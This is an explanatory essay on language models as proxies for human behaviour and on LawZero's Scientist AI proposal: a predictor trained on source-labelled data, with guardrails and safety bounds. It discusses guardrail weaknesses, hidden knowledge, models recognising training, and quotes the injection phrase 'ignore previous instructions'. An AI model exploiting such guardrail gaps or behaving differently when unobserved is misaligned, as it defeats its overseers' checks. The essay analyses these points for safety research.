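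Schlegelmilch and Dome raise a similar doubt about Centaur, a language model that psychologists trained on about 10 million choices from 160 experiments and published in 2025. The psychologists reported that Centaur's internal activity helped predict brain scans of people making repeated choices. Schlegelmilch and Dome gave a much simpler model only the number of each trial, as in "This is trial 1". On randomly withheld trials, its median correlation with brain activity was about 0.6. Brain activity drifts slowly during a scan, so neighboring trials resemble each other, and a model can use the trial number alone to exploit this. When Schlegelmilch and Dome withheld trials systematically instead, the correlation fell to zero.

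Hullman and colleagues also cite work finding that Centaur's accuracy depended partly on how its creators had turned the experiments into text, and that its behavior can differ from people's. They quote the original claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Its creators had tested it on new participants and some new experiments, but testing some experiments can't establish a claim about all of them. Still, the model seems to have learned something general. In a later study by Binz and colleagues, which shares some authors with the original, Centaur beat the model it was made from by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training.

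### Profiles from earlier players

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of prediction in new conditions, in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. In each of three families of games played for money, they learned from one set of players and rules and tested on different players under different rules.

In the public-goods games, each player repeatedly decides how much money to put into a shared account that benefits the whole group. The researchers learned from 366 games and tested on 250 games under 40 new combinations of rules, such as whether players could talk to or punish one another. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. The researchers learned from games with two or three types of chip and tested on games with four. In the basic version of the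 third game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. The researchers learned from 596 versions with different payoffs and tested on 884 others.

One language model read each earlier player's record and rated features of their behavior from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each rating. A second model then played the simulated games with a profile from an earlier player in its prompt. The researchers tried each feature on the learning games and kept the one that most consistently brought the simulations closer to how people played. They added a second feature in the same way, but no third feature passed their test.

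The distance between the simulated and human results is the average amount by which the results in one set would have to move to match the other. The score rescales this distance so that 0 matches a simple reference, such as random play, and 100 is about as close as a second group of people would usually come. In the public-goods games, the reference was 0.258 away from the human results, and a second human sample would be 0.091 away. The best one-feature profile was 0.149 away, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between the reference and the second human sample.

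| What the proxy received | Public goods | Bargaining | 11–20 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Every feature the record supported | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of three general-purpose persona collections | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |

The best feature for public-goods games was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. For bargaining it was a tendency to propose trades of many chips at once, and for money requests it was sensitivity to the payoffs. The features ranked similarly under the old and new rules, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. Some features drawn from the research literature, such as making promises in public-goods games, made the simulations worse under both sets of rules.

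Longer profiles did not clearly improve predictions, and in bargaining they clearly made them worse. The result was different in a smaller test where only the people were new. The researchers redivided the bargaining data so that both halves contained games with two, three and four types of chip, and the complete profile scored 81.0, compared with 67.8 for the best single feature. These figures are rough because there were only 18 test games, but they suggest that someone who tested only on new people might choose the longer profile and then do worse when the game changed.

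Profiles from one family of games sometimes helped in another. Those from public-goods and bargaining games both improved the simulated money requests. But the best money-request profile scored −68.0 in public-goods games, far below the −1.0 for no profile. A user could not have foreseen this from the money-request data. One reason may be that a single request reveals little about how someone behaves in a group.

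The score for money requests also has a weakness, because it pools requests from all versions of the game with the same type of bonus rule. If everyone asked for the minimum under one set of payoffs and the maximum under another, a proxy that reversed the two would still match the pooled requests perfectly. When Na and colleagues compared each simulated request with people's choices in the same version, the proxy without a profile did better, with an average distance of 0.27 against 0.32 for the best single feature.

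This second comparison isn't decisive either, because it uses one simulated request per version and so favors predictions near the middle of the range. If people's requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an average distance of 0.25, while drawing at random from the correct distribution gives 0.33. So it remains unclear whether the profiles help predict how people respond to a particular change in payoffs, which someone designing a new rule would want to know.

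Na and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-5-mini playing the games, and also tried GPT-5.1 in its place. In bargaining, the newer model scored 91.6 without a profile, so it hardly needed one. In public-goods games, it scored −9.3 without a profile and 58.6 with one. A stronger model may therefore fix the problem in one kind of situation but not in another, and the user can only find out which by comparing the model's behavior with people's.

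### What a successful test licenses

Hullman and colleagues ask what researchers can conclude from results like these. They describe a common approach, "validate-then-simulate", in which a researcher shows that a proxy matches people in some situations and then uses it in related ones without collecting more human data. Some advocates would go much further and use proxies to study people from the past, future attitudes, or versions of the Stanford prison experiment too unethical to run.

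Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. A proxy that matches people in the tested situations may still be systematically wrong in the next one, and its output there won't show the error. Adding simulated participants doesn't correct the error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what the proxy predicts, which may be far from what people would do.

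The alternative they recommend is statistical calibration, which uses real people to correct the proxy. In its simplest form, for an average, the estimate is

proxy's average over many simulated people + average of (human answer − proxy's answer) over a smaller human sample.

Suppose a proxy predicts that 62% of 10,000 simulated people would support a policy. Researchers also ask 500 real people, and 52% support it, but the proxy predicted 60% for the same 500. Subtracting this 8-point overestimate from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. If the 500 people are a random sample of the population in question, this correction cancels the proxy's errors on average, however large they are.

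The correction removes the bias but may save little money. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated people, the proxy reduces the estimate's variance by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with individual answers. At a correlation of 0.2, like the one Ahn and colleagues cite, the reduction is 4%, so 500 people plus the proxy give about as precise an estimate as 520 people alone. A proxy that can't predict how individuals differ therefore helps little here, even if it gets the averages nearly right.

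Researchers can also try to learn a correction to a model's predictions from past experiments and apply it to new ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* checks this approach on A/B tests, which show two versions of something to random groups of users and compare the results. It fits corrections to some experiments from the website Upworthy and tests them on others. A simple linear correction failed, because the corrected effects still differed from the human ones. Even a correction that passed this check might fail on a new experiment that differed from all the past ones.

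### Where no human data will come

The case for trusting a proxy without checks is strongest when the new situation comes from the same pool as the tested ones. If researchers can list thousands of possible sets of rules for a public-goods game and test the proxy on 40 chosen at random, its average error on those 40 is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest. The proxy could still make a large error on a particular set of rules.

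Outside the pool, researchers have to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to those in it, and the experiments show that this is difficult. Money-request and public-goods games are both strategy games with small cash payments, yet a profile that improved predictions in one worsened them in the other. A society recovering from a nuclear war, or a person who has been thinking for a thousand years, differs far more from an economic game, and nobody has a way to measure the difference.

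The studies also cover a narrow range of behavior, since participants mostly picked an option, gave a rating or named an amount. The proposals for predicting human judgment instead require a model to predict what a careful person would conclude about a difficult question, often after reading other people's arguments. A model might be bad at guessing who likes jazz but good at predicting which proof a mathematician would accept, because the mathematician's answer depends less on personal taste. Or it might predict people's everyday choices well and their considered judgments badly. Accuracy on questionnaires and games is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict considered judgments.

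Hullman and colleagues describe a way to use a language model's predictions without having to trust them, which they call "simulate-then-validate". Researchers simulate many possible experiments, use the results to choose which are worth running, and then run those with people. A wrong prediction can waste some of their effort or lead them to miss a good idea, but it isn't treated as a finding. The method works only when somebody can run the chosen experiment, so it can't be used for the questions where a faithful predictor would be most valuable.

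## Training a predictor to separate facts from what people say

Most of the text that language models train on records what people said. A model that predicts this text well has learned what people would say about a dam, a drug or a program, but that does not guarantee that it can tell users what is true. The Scientist AI is a proposal to build the distinction between what people say and what is true into the training data. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its central component, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, and argue that training is unlikely to make this predictor dangerous.

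The plan has three stages. Software first rewrites the training text to state the source of every claim. Developers then train a randomly initialized network to approximate the posterior, the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after updating on the rewritten data. When people use the predictor, separate code checks each answer for danger and withholds the risky ones.

### Claims and facts in different grammar

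When somebody makes a false statement, it is still true that they made it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. It is true that Ptolemy wrote this, even though the claim is false.

Bengio and colleagues call the rewriting step contextualization. It turns the training data into two kinds of record. A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with where and when. A factual observation records a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proved statement. The software treats anything else as a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement when rewritten as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

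The two kinds of record have different grammar, so a user can ask about either. "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a question about the society, and "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a question about the Earth. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to write more of them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on the rewritten text would mainly learn from each new page about the people who make the claim.

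The same step should give some protection against malicious text. The predictor would treat the words "ignore previous instructions" on a web page as a record of what the page's author wrote, not as an instruction.

Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm, and nobody has published a working version. Some of the decisions it has to make are hard. For example, a table of blood pressures in a journal article could count as measurements or as the authors' claim to have made them. The predictor takes factual records as certain, so if the software records invented measurements as facts, the predictor has to find some other explanation for them. If they are recorded as a claim, it can discount them as it learns more about the source. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers,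 but nobody can measure the error rate without an algorithm.

### Two sources that disagree

Suppose a dam may have a crack inside its wall, and nobody will ever cut the wall open to look. The rewritten data contain two records:

- The inspector's report of May 3 stated: "The wall has a crack."
- The operator's press release of May 9 stated: "The wall has no crack."

Both records are true, because both documents exist. Bengio and colleagues also require the system to consider the statement "The wall has a crack" in the factual form. Its truth is a latent variable that may help explain why the two sources wrote what they did. A second network, the Explainer, generates other possible explanations, such as "The operator wants to avoid paying for repairs", but the predictor assigns the probabilities.

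Suppose one in five walls of this type has a crack. The predictor has learned from other dams that this inspector reports a crack in 90% of cracked walls and 10% of sound ones. The operator denies having a crack 95% of the time when there is one and 99% of the time when there isn't. The odds of a crack start at 1 to 4. The inspector's report multiplies them by 9, and the operator's denial multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The final odds are about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 68%.

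The same numbers give a probability of at least 96% that the operator's next press release will also deny the crack. This doesn't conflict with the earlier answer, which was about the wall rather than what the operator will say. A model that only continued press releases would write another denial.

A measurement can then shift the answer. If a gauge in the wall gives a reading four times as likely with a crack as without one, the probability rises to about 90%.

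The source of each record also matters. If the operator publishes 1,000 more denials, they should barely change the predictor's estimate, because a company that has denied a crack once will probably keep denying it. A predictor that treated them as independent reports would multiply the odds of a crack in the wall by 0.96 a thousand times, bringing them close to zero.

### How training reaches an answer that nobody scores

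Nobody will compare the 68% with the actual wall. Training affects the 68% only indirectly, because the predictor's answers have to be consistent with each other and with the records.

For example, if 20% of walls have cracks and the inspector's error rates are as above, the inspector should report a crack at 26% of dams. A predictor that used the same error rates but a crack rate of only 1% would predict reports at 11% of dams. The inspector's records would show that this prediction was too low, even if nobody had opened a wall.

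However, the predictor could also match the 26% by assuming that 1% of walls have cracks and that the inspector raises a false alarm at about 25% of sound ones. The reports alone can't rule this out. Ruling it out requires other evidence, such as a few walls that somebody opened, and the predictor then has to apply what it learned from them to the walls that stay closed.

The posterior also defines a correct probability for questions that no observation will settle. Once developers fix the prior and the data, the rules of probability determine how likely the crack is. Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability is below 70%" is then a mathematical claim that is either true or false, even when the question is about something unobservable, such as a person's intentions.

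They require a training objective that equals zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question, including the uncheckable ones, but they don't give a formula for it. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a realistic body of data, so a real objective would have to detect errors through contradictions like the one about the inspector's reports.

Bengio and colleagues also want the predictor to avoid confidence that the posterior doesn't support. With a tolerance of 10%, a failure is an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or an answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on almost all the questions people will ask, which is most of what we wanted to know about the questions we can't check.

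### The premises that carry the argument

The argument depends mainly on two premises. The first is that explanations containing facts will come to dominate the posterior because they compress the data better. Suppose 100 engineers each say whether a wall has a crack, and each is independently right 90% of the time. If we treat their statements as unrelated, and "yes" and "no" as equally likely, we need 100 bits to record them. If we include the state of the wall as a shared cause, we need 1 bit for the wall and about 0.47 bits for each engineer, or about 48 bits in total. Because the prior favors shorter explanations, this saving favors the explanation that includes the state of the wall.

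However, a shared cause may not be a fact about the wall. If all the engineers use the same ultrasound device, "the device would show a crack" explains their statements at least as well as "the wall has a crack". The two explanations differ only for cracks that the device can't detect. The vault problem is the same, except that it involves a camera instead of an ultrasound device.

Bengio and colleagues answer that many kinds of evidence tie a word to its meaning. "Crack" also appears in records of leaks, physics textbooks, accounts of dam failures and translations of all of these. A predictor that used the word to mean "whatever the device shows" would need a special rule for dams, which would make its explanation longer. This is a good argument against strange meanings that fit only one part of the data. It is weaker against a broad alternative such as "what well-informed people would conclude",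 whose relation to "true" is simple and much the same in every field.

The second premise is that the distinction between facts and claims will generalize through language. Almost everything the predictor learns about history or politics will come from claims. It would have to learn how the factual form works from measurements, proofs and program outputs, then use it correctly in fields where its training data rarely or never includes that form. The predictor does at least practice using the factual form in those fields, because the system always includes the truth of a claim among the possible explanations.

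Bengio and colleagues present both premises as assumptions that developers should test in any real system. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same after paraphrase and translation, whether they are consistent with contradictions and implications between statements, and whether the predictor separates "X" from "someone claimed X" in fields where the training data are mostly claims.

These tests could reveal many failures, but a predictor that estimated expert opinion could pass most of them, since expert opinion is also mostly consistent and stays the same when translated. A more demanding test would use questions that most sources got wrong, and developers would keep the decisive measurement out of the training data. Most of Canavan and colleagues' methods sorted PolitiFact statements by political leaning, which gives some reason to expect difficulty, but the researchers used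 ordinary language models whose training text nobody had rewritten.

### Hidden knowledge

Friedl and colleagues say that their theorem about evaluation simulators also covers the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, so the disagreement isn't between two separate groups. The theorem assumes that training doesn't favor one capable system over another, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope that compression will favor the factual reading. Avoiding the theorem's conclusion therefore depends on the first premise.

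The requirement that the training objective be zero only at the correct posterior for every question also assumes that part of the problem is already solved. Such an objective would penalize an evaluation simulator, because its answers about hidden facts would be wrong, but developers have to build the objective from observable records and a prior. If both readings of "The wall has a crack" fit all the records equally well, only the prior can favor the intended one.

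Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting hidden knowledge, but they offer a safeguard for knowledge that the system can put into words. The Explainer must state the hidden facts behind a prediction, the predictor assigns a probability to each, and those probabilities determine the final answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should therefore produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes.

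This safeguard doesn't cover knowledge in the network's internal activity that never appears in an explanation. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety result doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because a network would need to hide many related facts in a coordinated way to cause the kinds of harm they consider. That may be true of a plan to escape human control, but it doesn't help a user who asks whether a particular program has a flaw and gets one wrong answer.

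### Publishing an answer

In this design, the predictor treats publishing a prediction as an intervention. If we learn that a well-informed forecaster puts the risk of a run on a bank at 95%, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. But if somebody sets the published number to 95%, the number is not evidence about the bank's past and can only affect what customers do next.

Bengio and colleagues write an intervention as do(published answer = q). Adding it to a question may change the predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones. During training, the predictor answers questions of the form "If you were to output q, what would be the probability of Y?" for different values of q. It can therefore learn to forecast the effects of its answers even though training never rewards it for those effects. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions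 accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data.

Separate code, called the scaffold, chooses which number to publish, so the predictor doesn't. The scaffold looks for a number that would still be correct after publication. In the bank example, where either 20% or 95% would be correct once published, the developers could write a rule that picks the one with the lower risk of harm. If no number would still be correct, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. The choice still affects the world, but it follows a rule that people can read and change.

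The scaffold also contains the guardrail. The developers specify a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the answer is withheld and 3 in 10,000 if it is released. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

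Many small increases can still add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, every answer would pass the guardrail, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the guardrail is adequate over a whole period of use. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the cautious choice, which it may not be in an emergency room.

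Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version accept only questions in the factual form, and none about what agents would do, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The ban on questions about agents' actions would also exclude most of the proposals for predicting human judgment.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Developers can train a predictor to forecast floods without giving it any reason to cause or prevent them. They can penalize it for departing from the posterior probability of a flood. Under Bengio and colleagues' rules, they must not reward it because its forecast led a town to build a wall, or because the flood it forecast then happened. They also can't compare several saved versions of the predictor and keep the one whose published forecasts turned out best.

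In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, developers fix the data before training starts and use only those data to adjust the predictor and choose among its versions. If they later observe what its answers led to, they can add those observations as ordinary records to the data for a new training run. They would also have to save new labels from random checks like Christiano's for the next run.

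The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetries between possible futures. Suppose we can relabel the future without changing the past or any prior probabilities. A consequence-invariant training process must then treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart the same way, so it can't favor one of two equally probable futures over the other.

In the paper's example, a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

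But left and right are mirror images here. If the predictor itself is consequence-invariant and announces 75% at position 3, it must announce 25% at position −3. Steering to +5 requires 75% at both, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't do it. It could still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. (Bengio and colleagues describe a variant on a circle with a random starting offset, where this exception disappears.)

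It is unclear how much this protects against real harms. The events we care about, such as whether people keep control of an AI system, rarely have an equally probable mirror image. Bengio and colleagues leave open how many useful symmetries people could express in ordinary language. They also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behavior, and that they haven't fully worked out how the formal version relates to the informal rule against rewarding consequences.

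Consequence-invariant training removes one cause of hidden goals, but it doesn't by itself rule out a network that acquires a goal by accident and still predicts accurately during training. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are rare.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. They then divide all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Two quantities determine the bound:

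- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random initial values.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the same limit.

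The table uses invented values.

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

No probability exceeds 1, so the bounds in the last two rows rule nothing out. The bound is informative only if C_bad is smaller than 1/R_shell, and nobody can currently calculate either number for a real system.

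The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^(−20,000) would make all 10,000.

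They present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends heavily on independence. If one predictor in a thousand had a single blind spot that made it underestimate the harm of all 10,000 messages, the share would be at least 1 in 1,000.

One such blind spot appears with the guardrail rule, which compares the probability of harm with and without release and so never blocks anything if the predictor gives the same probability in both cases. An untrained network that answers 50% to every question would give useless rather than harmful answers on its own, but as the chatbot's guard it would approve every message. In that use, the share of dangerous predictors in the band where training begins could be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative. Developers could add a limit on the absolute probability of harm, so that an answer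 of 50% would also block the message.

C_bad is hard to judge for a different reason. Training is very good at finding rare networks, since almost no random network predicts well. Sorting by loss removes that effect, because it compares only predictors with about the same loss. Danger could still be accidentally linked to features that training responds to, such as the steepness of the loss. Bengio and colleagues expect any such link to be weak, because nothing in the objective refers to consequences. But random networks essentially never fall in the low-loss bands where a trained predictor ends up, so researchers can't estimate the initial share there by random sampling.

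An appendix gives a more detailed bound for a single band:

e^(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here K measures how well the features that training responds to identify dangerous predictors, K₀ measures how far random initialization favors them, and N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare those patterns are, where d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer. If dΨ is 1,000 and the other terms total 100, the bound is e^(−900). If dΨ falls to 50, the bound is e^50, which is uninformative. Counting questions may overstate the rarity, because one set of network weights produces all the answers, so they can't vary independently. Bengio and colleagues recognize that dΨ can shrink sharply if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

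Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result. If training brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, and a guardrail based on the posterior itself would be safe, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This result gives no guarantee for real predictors, because their training always stops before the limit.

### What the posterior can miss

Both results measure danger by the posterior, not by what would happen. Suppose a new industrial process is certain to poison a river, but the available data support only a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A faithful predictor reports one in a million, the guardrail releases the answer, and the predictor doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The theorems also exclude deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, and training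 data that somebody selected to steer the result.

The posterior could also be wrong because its prior favors short descriptions, which raises the worry about agents inside short programs. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If an explanation involving such an agent became likely, the Explainer should reveal it, and the predicted harm should make the guardrail stricter. This reply works when the explanation predicts the agent's harmful acts, but it is less convincing if the agent decides what the explanation predicts, because the agent could make it predict no harm.

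### From the design to a working system

By early December 2026, LawZero had not published an implementation or a test of the complete predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper in July, describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

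The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November tests existing language models, not the Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often without error. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognize that it is in training. The question matters for any predictor that might behave differently when nobody is scoring it.

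According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Developers can check some estimates against what happens when an action goes ahead, but they won't learn what a blocked action would have done.

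Researchers could test parts of the idea sooner by further training an existing language model on rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence about safety and accuracy. They don't plan to build the final predictor this way, because a model that has already learned to continue human text may retain what the rewriting is supposed to keep out.
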